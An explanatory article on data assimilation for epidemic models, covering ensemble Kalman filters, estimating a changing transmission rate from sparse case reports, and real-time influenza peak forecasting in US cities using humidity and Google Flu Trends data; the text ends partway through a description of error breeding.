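# Data assimilation for epidemic models with changing parameters, and forecasting from sparse observations

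## How an epidemic model is corrected as case reports arrive

Data assimilation is a family of methods for correcting a running model with observations as they arrive. In weather forecasting, its best-known use, a forecast centre runs a model of the atmosphere, compares the run with readings from ground stations and satellites, moves the model part of the way towards those readings, and continues the run from there. Epidemiologists do the same with a model that tracks how many people can still catch an infection and how many are carrying it. Their observations are mostly counts of reported cases. The corrected model gives them estimates of things nobody observes directly, such as how fast the disease is spreading this week, and a forecast for the weeks ahead.

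Data assimilation is difficult for epidemics mainly because the speed at which a disease spreads keeps changing and has to be estimated from few data. That speed depends on what people do, on the season and on the pathogen itself, whereas the laws that govern the atmosphere stay the same from week to week. A weather model also takes in readings from thousands of places, while an epidemic model often gets one weekly count that misses many infections.

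### The SIR and SEIR models

A compartmental model divides a population into groups and uses equations for the flow between them. The simplest common one, the SIR model, has three groups: S people are susceptible, I are infectious, and R have recovered or died. In a population of constant size N,

dS/dt = −β(t) S I / N

dI/dt = β(t) S I / N − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

Here γ is the rate at which people stop being infectious, so the average infectious period is D = 1/γ. The transmission rate β(t) is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Only the fraction S/N is susceptible, so each infectious person infects β(t)S/N people per day, and the I infectious people together cause β(t)SI/N new infections per day.

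For many diseases there is a gap between catching the infection and passing it on. The SEIR model adds a group E for people in that gap. Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, write it as

dS/dt = −β(t) S I / N

dE/dt = β(t) S I / N − α E

dI/dt = α E − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

where 1/α is the average incubation period. Models of this type also serve for contagion other than disease: Wang and Lu (2025), in *Estimating contagion dynamics models on networks via data assimilation*, list computer viruses and opinions among their uses.

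Epidemiologists usually report β(t) in the form of a reproduction number. The basic reproduction number R0(t) is the average number of people one case would infect if everyone were susceptible, and in both models it equals β(t) D. The effective reproduction number Re(t) is the average number one case infects given current immunity:

Re(t) = R0(t) S/N = β(t) D S/N

In this literature, R0 is written as R0(t) because the transmission rate β changes over time, though textbooks often treat R0 as a fixed property of a disease. Wunrow, Pei and colleagues (*Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers*, 2025) recommend R0(t) for long-range planning and Re(t) for judging current transmission intensity.

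Putting Re(t) into the SIR equation for I gives dI/dt = γ I (Re(t) − 1), so infections rise when Re is above 1 and fall when it is below. Small changes in β have a large effect on growth near that threshold. If β is 0.5 per day, the infectious period is four days, and 60% of the population is still susceptible, then R0 = 2, Re = 1.2, and infections grow at 5% a day, doubling in about two weeks. If β rises to 0.6, Re becomes 1.44 and infections grow at 11% a day, doubling in a little over six days.

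### Why the transmission rate changes

If β is constant and nobody is born or loses immunity, S and therefore Re can only fall, so the epidemic rises once and then declines. Real epidemics often rise again. *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters for forecasting COVID-19 cases* describes a case curve with several peaks that looked nothing like a simulation with fixed parameters. The model fit the curve well only when some parameters could change over time.

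Behaviour and policy account for part of the change in the transmission rate β. Lal, Huang and Li (2021), in *An application of the ensemble Kalman filter in epidemiological modelling*, name lockdowns, distancing, quarantine, masks and hand hygiene as reasons why β changed during the COVID-19 epidemic in Hubei. New variants can raise transmissibility within weeks, and the transmissibility of influenza and other respiratory infections varies with the season each year.

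One way to handle a changing transmission rate β is to specify the form of the change in advance. Lal and colleagues hold β at a constant β0 until the lockdown date, and afterwards let it follow β0 exp(−(t − t_lockdown)/τ) + β1, a decay towards a low final level β1. In their synthetic test β0 is 0.256 per day, β1 is 0.001 and τ is about 14 days. All three values are unknown, but they are easier to estimate because they don't change over time. The approach is reasonable if the modeller knows when the change happened and has guessed its form correctly. It helps little with unanticipated changes, which are the ones a health agency most wants to know about. For those, β(t) has to be inferred from the case reports themselves.

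### What the case reports leave out

Let Z be the number of people who become infectious during one reporting interval, which in the SEIR model is the total of αE over that interval. If a fraction ρ of infections is reported, the expected number of reported cases is ρZ, and surveillance data inform the model only through this product.

The first limitation is the time resolution of the data. Many surveillance systems publish weekly totals, as in the European influenza records used in *Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring*, so a change in transmission on a Tuesday can show up only in the total for the whole week. A single data series must also constrain several hidden quantities. Wunrow and colleagues track six quantities (S, I, R, β, D and daily new infections), and only the last corresponds to anything in the data.

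Under-reporting also complicates the correction. For the Omicron wave in Manhattan, Wunrow and colleagues assumed that 28.37% of infections appeared in the case counts and held that share constant for seven months. If the true share fell as people switched to home tests, reported cases would fall with it, and the model would wrongly estimate a drop in transmission. A decline in reported cases fits a lower reporting fraction ρ, a lower transmission rate or both. Because of this identifiability problem, Temfack and Wyse fix ρ from expert knowledge.

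Reporting delays also distort the estimate, because people wait to be tested and are counted days after they fall ill. Wunrow and colleagues smoothed the Manhattan counts over seven days to remove the weekend dip but did not correct for delay. They warn that this omission could bias reproduction numbers downwards while cases are rising.

Finally, counts are noisy even when all of this is under control, so the modeller has to choose an observation error variance V, the assumed variance of the error in a reported count. If reports followed a Poisson distribution, V would equal the expected count, so 100 expected cases would come with a standard deviation of 10. Real counts scatter more than that, so Temfack and Wyse also consider a negative binomial distribution with variance ρZ + φ(ρZ)², where ρZ is the expected count and φ sets the extra scatter. Wunrow and colleagues set V to the square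 of the case count divided by 50, with a floor of 10, which gives a standard deviation of about 14% of the count when the floor doesn't apply. They chose these constants empirically. Most surveillance systems don't measure V directly, and the choice of V affects how far each report moves the model.

### Forecast, then update

The correction runs as a cycle, and *COVID-19 pandemic dynamics in India, the SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant* uses a typical version. The researchers start 500 copies of an SEIR-type model, each with compartment sizes and parameters drawn at random from a plausible range, and run them forward for one week. The 500 results form the prior, the distribution before the new data are included. The researchers then combine the prior with that week's reported cases and deaths to get the posterior, the updated distribution from which the next week's run starts.

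Bayes' rule says what the combination should be. Write x for the state, the full list of quantities the method tracks, and y for a report. Then

p(xₜ | y₁…yₜ) ∝ p(yₜ | xₜ) · p(xₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

On the left is the posterior, the probability of each possible state given every report so far. The first factor on the right is the likelihood: how probable this week's report would be if that state were the true one. The second is the prior, which the model produces by carrying last week's posterior forward:

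p(xₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) = ∫ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) p(xₜ₋₁ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) dxₜ₋₁

The update needs only the last posterior and the new report, so old reports don't have to be processed again. For epidemic models, the integral has no exact solution because new infections depend on the product of S and I, which makes the model nonlinear. It therefore has to be approximated. Particle filters weight many model runs by how well they match the data. Kalman-type filters treat the distributions as Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance matrix describe them.

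With Gaussian distributions the update becomes simple arithmetic. Let the prior for this week's reported cases have mean m and variance P. A report y arrives with error variance V. The precisions (the inverses of the variances) add up, so the posterior variance is 1/(1/P + 1/V). The posterior mean is

m_new = m + K (y − m), with K = P / (P + V)

The difference y − m is the innovation, the part of the report that the model did not predict. The Kalman gain K sets how far the innovation moves the estimate. K is close to 1 when the model is much more uncertain than the data, which moves the estimate almost all the way to the report, and close to 0 when the data are much more uncertain than the model, which leaves the estimate almost unchanged. The posterior variance can also be written as (1 − K) P.

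Any other quantity in the state gets its own gain. For a quantity x that is linked to the predicted cases ŷ,

K_x = Cov(x, ŷ) / (P + V)

and x moves by K_x times the innovation. In matrix notation this is K = ΣHᵀ(HΣHᵀ + V)⁻¹, where Σ is the prior covariance of the whole state and H picks out what the surveillance system counts. In the SEIR model of Temfack and Wyse, H has ρ in the position of Z and zeros elsewhere.

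### Two ways to update an ensemble

The original Kalman filter, from 1960, carries Σ forward with formulas that hold for linear models. The ensemble Kalman filter (EnKF), which Geir Evensen introduced in 1994 for ocean modelling, instead runs an ensemble, a set of copies of the model with different states, and calculates P and every covariance from the copies. The model can be highly nonlinear, and the method assumes Gaussian distributions only in the update step.

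*Analysis Scheme in the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (Burgers, van Leeuwen and Evensen, 1998) showed that the obvious way to update the ensemble, applying the Kalman formula to each member i with the same report y, leaves it too narrow. Each member's distance from the ensemble mean is multiplied by 1 − K, so the variance is multiplied by (1 − K)² when it should be multiplied by 1 − K. With a prior variance P = 1 and an observation variance V = 1, the posterior variance should be 0.5, but this method gives 0.25. The mean is still correct, which helped the error go unnoticed. Evensen's first test had also used very accurate observations, with V = 0.02 and P = 1, so the error in the posterior variance was under 2% of the prior variance, small enough to be mistaken for sampling noise.

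Their remedy was to give each member its own slightly different copy of the report:

xᵢ,new = xᵢ + K (y + eᵢ − ŷᵢ), with eᵢ drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance V

The random terms add back the missing variance, K²V. This is the perturbed-observation EnKF, which Lal and colleagues use for COVID-19.

More than twenty years later, one of the three returned to the argument in *A consistent interpretation of the stochastic version of the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (van Leeuwen, 2020). This version adds the noise to each model run's predicted count instead of to the case report, because the report already contains one draw of measurement error and the run contains none. Perturbing the report has no principled derivation. Both versions give the same posterior mean and covariance in the Gaussian case, but their results differ when the errors are skewed. Small case counts are skewed,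 so the distinction might matter in a small outbreak.

The ensemble adjustment Kalman filter (EAKF) avoids the random numbers. Anderson (2001), in *An Ensemble Adjustment Kalman Filter for Data Assimilation*, derived a way to shift and shrink the ensemble so that its mean and variance exactly match those given by Gaussian theory. Anderson (2003), in *A Local Least Squares Framework for Ensemble Filtering*, recast the method as two short steps. Wunrow and colleagues apply this version to epidemics.

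Step one deals with the predicted cases alone. Move their mean from m to m_new with the Kalman formula, and pull every member towards the new mean by the factor a:

ŷᵢ,new = m_new + a (ŷᵢ − m), with a = √(V / (P + V))

Since a² = 1 − K, the variance ends up at (1 − K) P with no noise added.

Step two carries the change over to everything else. For each quantity x in the state, fit a straight line through the ensemble with ŷ on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical. Its slope is b = Cov(x, ŷ)/P. Each member's x then changes by b times the change in that member's predicted cases:

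xᵢ,new = xᵢ + b (ŷᵢ,new − ŷᵢ)

Anderson's 2001 comparison used a toy atmosphere model with 40 variables, in which the true state was known. With 20 members, the deterministic filter (the EAKF) had a root-mean-square error of 0.390, compared with 0.476 for the perturbed-observation filter. Random perturbations produce chance correlations between unrelated quantities, which push the state estimate in wrong directions. Anderson expected the EAKF's advantage to be largest for small ensembles. Epidemic studies commonly run hundreds of members to track ten or so quantities, so the gap could well be smaller there.

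### Estimating a parameter that nobody observes

Surveillance systems do not report the transmission rate β, so modelers usually add it to the state as if it were another compartment, giving an augmented state such as (S, E, I, R, Z, log β). The update formulas stay the same, and they adjust β through its covariance with the predicted cases, as they do the other state variables.

The link arises in the forecast step, because members with a high β produce more infections during the week and so predict more cases. If the reported count is above the ensemble mean, the members that predicted it better mostly have a high β, and the regression raises β for the whole ensemble. *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza* describes the same mechanism for the parameters of an influenza model, including the infectious period and the upper and lower limits of R0.

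Anderson tested the idea in 2001 on the toy atmosphere by adding the forcing constant, whose true value was 8, as a 41st variable. The filters received no observations of it and no information that it was constant. The EAKF estimated it with an average error of 0.023, compared with 0.108 for the perturbed-observation filter. Every observation is weakly related to such a constant, so chance correlations can distort its estimate at many points, and noise in the update does more damage than it does to an ordinary variable. Estimating β is a close parallel, with the important difference that β can change over time, while Anderson's constant did not.

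The amount of information a case report gives about β depends on the phase of the epidemic. In the SIR model, new infections per day are β S I / N, so raising β by one unit adds S I / N infections per day. When I is very small, all ensemble members predict almost no cases whatever their β, so the covariance between β and predicted cases is close to zero, and a week of reports gives almost no information about transmission. The SEIR model also has a lag. A change in β today alters how many people enter E today, but those people reach I, and appear in the reports, only after an incubation period.

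The bigger difficulty is that the filter has to estimate other quantities along with β. More cases than predicted could mean that β is higher than estimated, that more people are infectious, or that fewer are immune. The filter splits the correction among these quantities in proportion to their covariances with the predicted cases, and those covariances depend on the modeller's starting assumptions as well as the data. If the initial spread in S is too narrow, the filter will wrongly attribute changes in S to β. *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for online inference in stochastic epidemic models* (2025) uses a tighter prior on the recovery rate γ for a related reason, which is that γ correlates strongly with β, especially when transmission changes abruptly.

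### One update in numbers

Five ensemble members are far too few for real work but enough to follow by hand. Their transmission rates are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 per day, and they predict 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 reported cases for the week. The health authority then reports 130. The modeller has set V = 500, the variance of a negative binomial count with a mean of 100 and φ = 0.04, which gives a standard deviation of about 22 cases.

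The mean prediction is m = 100. The deviations from it are −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, their squares add up to 4000, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of members) gives P = 1000. So the gain is

K = 1000 / (1000 + 500) = 0.667

The innovation, the reported count minus the forecast, is 130 − 100 = 30 cases. The forecast has twice the variance of the report, so the update adds two thirds of the innovation, 20 cases, to the forecast. The posterior mean is 120 cases, closer to the report than to the forecast.

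The shrink factor is a = √(500/1500) = 0.577. A member that was 40 below the old mean is now 23.1 below the new one, at 96.9 cases. The posterior variance is 333, a third of the prior variance.

The next step is to update β. Its covariance with the predicted cases is 20/4 = 5, where 20 is the sum of the products of the deviations. The regression slope is 5/1000 = 0.005 per case. The lowest member's prediction rose by 36.9 cases, so its β rises by 0.185.

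| β before | Cases before | Cases after | β after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 96.9 | 0.485 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 108.5 | 0.542 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 120.0 | 0.600 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 131.5 | 0.658 |
| 0.7 | 140 | 143.1 | 0.715 |

A single report of 30 more cases than predicted has raised mean β from 0.5 to 0.6. With an infectious period of four days, that raises R0 from 2.0 to 2.4 and, with 60% of the population still susceptible, shortens the doubling time from about two weeks to about six days. The standard deviation of β has dropped from 0.158 to 0.091, again by the factor 0.577, because β and the predicted cases lie exactly on a straight line in this small ensemble. In a real ensemble other quantities also vary, so the points scatter around the line and β keeps more of its spread.

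The member in the bottom row predicted 140 cases, more than the 130 reported, yet its prediction and its β both increased. The EAKF moves all the members together and keeps them in order, so a single member can end up further from the reported count while the distribution as a whole gets closer to it.

Without its added noise, the perturbed-observation filter would move each member of the same ensemble two thirds of the way to 130, giving predictions of 106.7, 113.3, 120, 126.7 and 133.3, with a variance of 111. The noise adds K²V = 0.444 × 500 = 222 on average, which brings the expected variance to 333, the EAKF's value. With only five random draws, the actual variance could differ considerably from 333.

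The size of the correction depends strongly on V. If the modeller had set V to 4000, the gain would have been 0.2, the posterior mean 106 cases, and β would have moved only to 0.53.

### Why a constant parameter stops moving, and the random walk

Between two reports, the model equations change S, E, I and R but not β. The simplest forecast rule for a parameter is that next week's value equals this week's, and Lal and colleagues use this rule for their nine constants. Under it, forecasting never widens the spread of a parameter, so the spread shrinks with every update.

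The five-member example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose one unit of β keeps corresponding to 200 cases a week and V stays at 500. After n reports the variance of the predicted cases is 1/(1/1000 + n/500), which is 333 after one report, 200 after two and 48 after ten. The gain drops from 0.667 at the first report to 0.087 at the eleventh, so the change in β caused by a surplus of 30 cases drops from 0.1 to 0.013.

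If β is constant, the ensemble should narrow as reports arrive, because ten reports constrain β better than one and the eleventh needs less weight. But if a new variant changes β in week eleven, the ensemble will by then be so narrow that it will take months to catch up. Lal and colleagues note that the variance of the parameters can collapse within a few cycles, and they slow the collapse by multiplying each parameter correction by a damping factor between 0 and 1. Others widen the ensemble, a step called inflation, to prevent filter divergence, in which the estimates stop following the data altogether.

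A different answer is to tell the model that β changes. Temfack and Wyse, like many before them, let its logarithm follow a random walk:

log βₜ = log βₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with εₜ drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance ν²

Each ensemble member takes its own random step in log β in every interval, so the spread of β widens during the forecast and narrows at each update. Stepping in log β keeps β positive and makes the steps proportional, so a step from 0.2 to 0.22 is as likely as one from 1.0 to 1.1. The volatility ν sets how fast β may change.

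In the example, suppose the random steps in β have a standard deviation of about 0.08 per week, or 16% of a β of 0.5. They add 250 to the variance of the predicted cases before each update. The variance then stops falling and settles at P = 500 before each report and 250 after it, because each report removes as much variance as the random steps add. The gain therefore stays at 0.5 however many reports have come in. The eleventh surplus of 30 cases moves β by 0.075, almost six times as far as it did with a constant β.

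A gain that never drops below one half also passes on at least half of every random fluctuation in the reports, so the estimate of β will wobble even when transmission is steady. A lower ν gives a smoother curve that responds later. Modellers choose ν in different ways. The step sizes in the COVID-19 model with several peaks were set by trial and error, while Temfack and Wyse estimate ν from the data along with the other unknowns. Some delay remains in any case. In the 2025 *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared* experiment, a particle method run on synthetic data with a random walk on log β followed several waves with a minor lag.

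Modellers use a random walk in transmission to represent the effects of causes nobody has recorded. Few believe that transmission literally follows a random walk, and *Inferring the effective reproductive number from deterministic and semi-deterministic compartmental models* explicitly disclaims this. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, a study of Ebola in Sierra Leone, the random walk represents the effects of behavioural change, public health interventions and anything else for which there was no information at the time.

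A random walk suits β better than it suits the other parameters. The incubation period of a disease changes little from week to week, and if a modeller gives it a random walk only to keep the spread of its estimated values from collapsing, the estimate can drift for no biological reason. Temfack and Wyse call this drift a well-known weakness of the augmented state, and their own method removes the constant parameters from that state.

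The random walk also limits the forecast. After the last report, the members run forward without further updates. Their central estimate of β stays at its current value, and the uncertainty around it grows with every step. *Estimating dynamic transmission rates with a Black-Karasinski process in stochastic SIHR models* objects to Brownian motion in general as a poor guide to transmission months ahead, because its variance grows in proportion to time without limit. The Black-Karasinski process pulls log β back towards a long-run level, so the variance stops growing. For a forecast of one or two weeks, the difference is probably small.

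## Influenza in US cities: forecasting the peak with an ensemble filter

Influenza spreads through American cities every winter, but the peak week and the number of people infected vary a great deal from year to year. A health agency that knew the peak week a month ahead could time its vaccine and antiviral supplies to match. In 2012 Jeffrey Shaman, an environmental health researcher at Columbia University, and Alicia Karspeck of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published a system for forecasting that week. It couples a small compartmental model to the EAKF, the deterministic filter that Anderson had developed for weather models. In *Flu outbreaks predicted with weather forecast techniques*, an article from UCAR, the consortium that runs the centre, Shaman recalls that about four years earlier Karspeck suggested borrowing weather forecasters' methods.

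### A transmission rate that follows the humidity

The model is an SIRS model, an SIR model in which recovered people slowly become susceptible again:

dS/dt = (N − S − I)/L − β(t) S I / N − α

dI/dt = β(t) S I / N − I/D + α

L is the average duration of immunity, in years, and D is the infectious period. The small constant α, one infection every ten days, stands for travellers who bring the virus in from elsewhere. The transmission rate is β(t) = R0(t)/D, and R0(t) depends on the weather:

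R0(t) = R0min + (R0max − R0min) e^(−a q(t)), with a = 180

Here q(t) is the specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. R0 would equal R0max in completely dry air, and it falls towards R0min as humidity rises. The value of a comes from laboratory experiments. In dry air, airborne influenza virus survives longer and guinea pigs infect one another more readily. Outdoor humidity can stand in for indoor humidity, where most transmission probably happens, because buildings control their temperature but rarely their moisture.

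Suppose R0max is 3 and R0min is 1. On a winter day with 3 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air, the exponential term is 0.58 and R0 is about 2.2. On a summer day with 12 grams, the term is 0.12 and R0 is about 1.2. If 60% of the population is susceptible, Re is 1.3 on the winter day, so infections increase, and 0.74 on the summer day, so they decline.

The formula sets how transmission varies, and the filter adjusts the constants in it (R0max and R0min) along with D, L and the compartments S and I. The filter does not estimate β(t) week by week, as it would with a random walk. The starting values are drawn at random from wide ranges: 1.3 to 4 for R0max, 0.8 to 1.3 for R0min, two to seven days for D, and two to ten years for L.

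This choice matters most during the forecast, when no more data arrive. The modeller can put the average humidity for each future day into the humidity formula, so the central estimate of R0 keeps changing, whereas under a random walk it would stay flat. But the formula doesn't include school holidays or more transmissible strains. If one of these changes transmission, the filter can only respond by adjusting constants that represent something else.

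### From web searches to infections

In 2012 the US had no official public weekly count of influenza cases for individual cities, so Shaman and Karspeck used Google Flu Trends, which estimated from search queries how many patients per 100,000 doctor visits had an influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning a fever above 37.8 °C with a cough or sore throat. Other viruses cause the same symptoms, and some circulate in early autumn, before influenza does. From the 2012–13 season the group therefore multiplied each city's Google estimate by the share of laboratory samples in its region that tested positive for influenza, and called the result ILI+. For example, if Google estimated 4,000 such patients per 100,000 visits and a quarter of samples were positive, ILI+ was 1,000.

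ILI+ describes people who see a doctor, while the model tracks infections in the whole population. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(infected this week) = ILI+ × P(visit) / P(visit | influenza)

The ratio of the two visit probabilities is a scaling factor that plays the same role as the reporting fraction ρ for ordinary case counts. Nobody measures it for each city and week. The group found that any value from 2 to 15 gave good forecasts of past seasons, and chose 2.5 for 2012–13, when a virulent strain probably led more sick people to see a doctor. Taken literally, 2.5 means that people with influenza were less likely to see a doctor than people in general, which is hard to believe. The factor is better regarded as a tuning constant that also compensates for other errors in the data.

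The group also set the observation error variance V by a rule of thumb, as a fixed baseline plus an amount that grew with the ILI+ of the previous three weeks. To prevent filter divergence, they widened the ensemble every week, multiplying the variance of predicted incidence by an inflation factor of 1.02 and raising every member's other quantities by 2%. Raising these quantities also raises their averages, which the filter has to correct. Of these choices, the scaling factor seems to matter most. *Influenza forecast optimization when using different surveillance data types and geographic scale*, a later study of the same system on official state and county data, found that this factor was critical to accuracy but V and the inflation factor were not.

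### New York, then 108 cities

Shaman and Karspeck first tested the filter retrospectively, on New York City's influenza seasons from 2003 to 2008. They gave it one week of Google data at a time and ran the model to the end of the season after each update. The ensemble had 250 members, according to the 2023 review *Application progress of ensemble forecast technology in influenza forecast*. The system predicted the peak week more than seven weeks in advance. Forecasting a future season would be a better test, because this one covered only a few winters in one city and the outcomes were known before the work began.

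In the winter of 2012–13 the group forecast influenza in 108 cities in real time and sent the results to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) every week. Each forecast had to wait for the laboratory data, which came out six days after the week ended. *Week 52 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch, 2013) gives the forecast that starts on 30 December. The group ran it on 4 January, the day the laboratory results for week 52 arrived.

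For each city and week, the group ran 150 ensembles of 200 members, one for each combination of 25 random draws of starting values and six starting dates in late summer and autumn. Each ensemble's forecast was the most common peak week among its members. A forecast counted as accurate if it fell within one week of the observed ILI+ peak.

Accuracy rose from 19% to 74% over the season as more reports came in. By week 52, when most cities had not yet peaked, 63% of the ensemble forecasts were accurate. This is a share of ensembles, although Columbia University's *First Real-Time Flu Forecast Successful* presents it as a share of cities. The system forecast Birmingham, Kansas City and Buffalo well throughout the winter but never forecast Phoenix, Chicago or New Orleans correctly.

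Influenza nearly always peaks in winter, so a forecast based only on past seasons would also be right some of the time. The group built comparison forecasts by drawing peak weeks at random from earlier seasons, and in one version drew only from seasons that resembled the current one so far. From week 49 the filter's forecasts were more accurate than all of these by a statistically significant margin, and at week 52 the filter produced nearly twice as many accurate forecasts as the best of them. The group also compared each city's forecast with the peak of a randomly chosen other city. From week 50 the forecasts fit their own cities significantly better, so the filter captured local differences as well as the national season.

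### Turning spread into a stated confidence

Ensemble members can disagree about the peak week by a few days or by months, and the size of the disagreement helps show how far to trust the forecast. The simplest way to turn it into a probability is to count members. If 120 of 200 peak within a week of the predicted week, the estimated chance that the real peak will do so is 60%. That estimate would be correct only if the ensemble reflected every source of error, and the ensemble leaves out some, including errors in the model itself.

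The group instead looked at how often similar earlier forecasts had been right. They ran the system on seven past seasons in 115 cities and binned the forecasts by lead time (how many weeks ahead the predicted peak was) and by the logarithm of the variance of the predicted peak weeks. They used the percentage of accurate forecasts in each bin as the confidence for new forecasts that fell in it. *Week 51 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2012) assigned its confidences this way before the season's outcome was known. Shaman and Kandula (2015), in *Improved Discrimination of Influenza Forecast Accuracy Using Consecutive Predictions*, describe the resulting forecasts, which might give a 60% chance that influenza will peak in four weeks, plus or minus one week.

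In 2012–13, the stated confidences were reasonably accurate across all the cities pooled together. Forecasts of a peak five weeks away with a log variance of 2 (a standard deviation of about 2.7 weeks) were right about half the time, slightly more often than expected from past seasons. Forecasts that the peak had already passed were right less often than their stated confidences.

Pooling the cities was important, since percentages based on each city's own history were poor guides, probably because seven seasons are too few. In New York, the past forecasts made with the new data showed no link between spread and accuracy, yet the one-to-three-week forecasts for 2012–13 were more accurate than any of the tables predicted. The weakness of pooling is that Chicago and Buffalo get the same confidence whenever their ensembles have the same spread and lead time.

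Shaman and Kandula later added a second indicator, the number of consecutive weeks in which the forecast had stayed the same. In the 2014–15 season, the weekly forecasts for Cary, North Carolina, drifted, while those for Indianapolis hardly moved. Over ten seasons in 95 cities and all 50 states, forecasts that had stayed the same for longer were right more often, and a table combining spread and persistence ranked forecasts by their eventual errors better than either did alone. Successive forecasts share almost all their data, so four identical forecasts in a row are much weaker evidence than four independent forecasts that agree. Checking whether forecasts given a 60% chance come true 60% of the time is slow because each city has one season a year, and Shaman and Kandula expect it to take decades.

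### When the Google estimates drifted

All these scores measure the forecasts against ILI+, which was inaccurate in January 2013, probably because media coverage of a severe season led many healthy people to search for influenza. In the first five weeks of the year, the Google-based series for ten large US regions averaged 2.2 times the equivalent series from the CDC's own reports from doctors. In nine of the ten regions, the Google-based series peaked between week 1 and week 4, after the CDC-based series had peaked in week 52. Some of the city forecasts that counted as accurate may therefore have matched a peak in searches that came after the peak in illness.

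A constant bias does little harm because the scaling factor absorbs it and the forecast and the target share it, but a bias that grows during the season has the same effect on the filter as rising transmission. The growing bias hurt the regional forecasts made with Google data, whose accuracy fell from 85.2% in week 48 to 46.7% in week 4. With CDC data, accuracy ranged from 59.5% to 90% and was highest in week 5.

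Scaling also inflated the counts so much that 17 of the 108 cities had more infections in one season than the model had people. A single-strain SIRS model in which immunity lasts for years cannot produce that many infections, however the filter adjusts its constants, and the forecasts for cities with very high totals were mostly too low. Peak forecasts also tended to be less accurate in cities with higher totals, and the correlation between total and accuracy was −0.30 in week 1.

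*Twitter improves influenza forecasting* reports that Google updated its model in August 2013. Google had changed the algorithm several times before that and never disclosed in detail how it worked. It stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Researchers still use the 2003–2015 estimates to test methods on past seasons, usually as Google first released them. The Columbia group turned to official surveillance data for newer forecasts but still made some use of search data. *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends* (Kandula, Pei and Shaman, 2019) uses Google's public data on search volumes to forecast hospital admissions.

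### What humidity added

The humidity formula is the most distinctive part of the design, and Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2017) tested how much it contributes to accuracy in *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast*. They forecast ten seasons in 95 cities in four ways. The first version left out humidity and had the filter estimate a single constant R0. The second used the humidity observed on each day, including the days after the forecast began, which no real forecaster could know. The third used the long-term average for each calendar day. The fourth used observed humidity up to the forecast and averages after it. Each version ran with four compartmental models and four filters. The filters came from the six that Yang, Karspeck and Shaman (2014) had compared on influenza records in *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting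 of Influenza*.

Including humidity improved the forecasts only slightly. At leads of one to four weeks, it made 3.8% more of the peak-week forecasts accurate and 4.4% more of the peak-height forecasts accurate, where an accurate height was one within 25% of the observed value. For the weekly numbers two to four weeks before the predicted peak, the version without humidity often had the smallest errors of the four. The filter can compensate for much of the missing seasonal change in R0 because it revises R0 after every report. The regional forecasts of 2012–13 also left out humidity and were still reliable.

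More surprisingly, forecasts using average humidity outperformed those using observed humidity. Shaman and colleagues also forecast artificial epidemics for 61 cities, which they generated from the SIRS model itself using observed humidity. Average humidity still ranked first or tied for first most consistently, so the main reason cannot be that the model is too crude to use daily weather. Storms and dry spells lasting a few days may shift the filter's estimates without providing much information about the weeks ahead.

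The 95 city series all came from one Google algorithm and rise and fall together, so they amount to far fewer than 95 independent tests, as noted in the study. This makes the statistical significance of the gains less certain than it would be if the series were independent.

### Why the peak is hard to see early

Two epidemics can look identical for weeks and then peak at different times. Suppose R0 is 2 and 60% of people are susceptible in one city, while R0 is 3 and 40% are susceptible in another. Re is 1.2 in both, so with a four-day infectious period, infections grow by 5% a day. If both cities start with the same small number of infectious people, their early case reports are the same. But infections stop growing when the susceptible share falls to 1/R0, which is 50% in the first city and 33% in the second. In the basic SIR model, the second city peaks about eight days earlier, at two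 thirds of the height. Until the curve begins to bend, the reports provide almost no information for telling the cities apart, so the filter has to rely on its starting ranges for R0 and susceptibility.

*Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza* measured how fast such uncertainty grows. The experiment used 1,000 artificial outbreaks with New York's humidity and disturbed each in two ways. In the first, 100 copies of the outbreak started with errors of about 10% in S and I. In the second, the copies started from the correct values, but every flow between compartments received random shocks of the same relative size. The researchers then tracked how far the copies diverged over six weeks.

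Both kinds of error grew exponentially when they entered before the peak and stayed roughly stable when they entered after it. Errors in the starting values did more damage. With random shocks, the standard deviation of the copies stayed at about 11% of their mean. With wrong starting values it passed 18% within a week. The equation for a small error (δS, δI) shows why timing matters so much:

dδI/dt = (1/D) [ (R0 I/N) δS + (Re − 1) δI ]

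While Re is above 1, an error in I grows at the same rate as the epidemic, and an error in S keeps adding to it. Once Re drops below 1, the second term shrinks the error. A forecaster therefore gains more from a better estimate of the current S and I than from simulating chance more carefully, at least for a city-sized population. The experiment assumed correct equations and parameters, so real forecasts have further sources of error.

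The EAKF itself makes one error of this kind, because it uses a straight regression line for the curved relation between S and predicted cases. The first city above starts with 1,000 infectious people and, growing at 5% a day, has about 1,420 after a week. If 70% of people had been susceptible, it would have about 2,010, or 590 more. If 50% had been, it would still have 1,000, or 420 fewer. Raising S therefore changes predicted cases more than lowering it by the same amount, and the difference grows with time.

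Pei and Shaman (2017), in *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks*, replaced the straight line with a curve. By structural errors they mean errors that grow in a regular pattern because of the model's own equations, so their method does not repair a wrong model. They borrowed a technique called error breeding from weather forecasting:

1. Take an ensemble member as it stood after last week's update, and remove the errors that the EAKF has just estimated in its other quantities.
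2. Make many copies with small random changes in S, and run them all forward to this week.
3. Plot the difference in S against the difference in predicted cases, and fit a cubic curve.
4. Compare the member's predicted cases with the EAKF's updated value, read the corresponding error in S off the curve, and subtract it.

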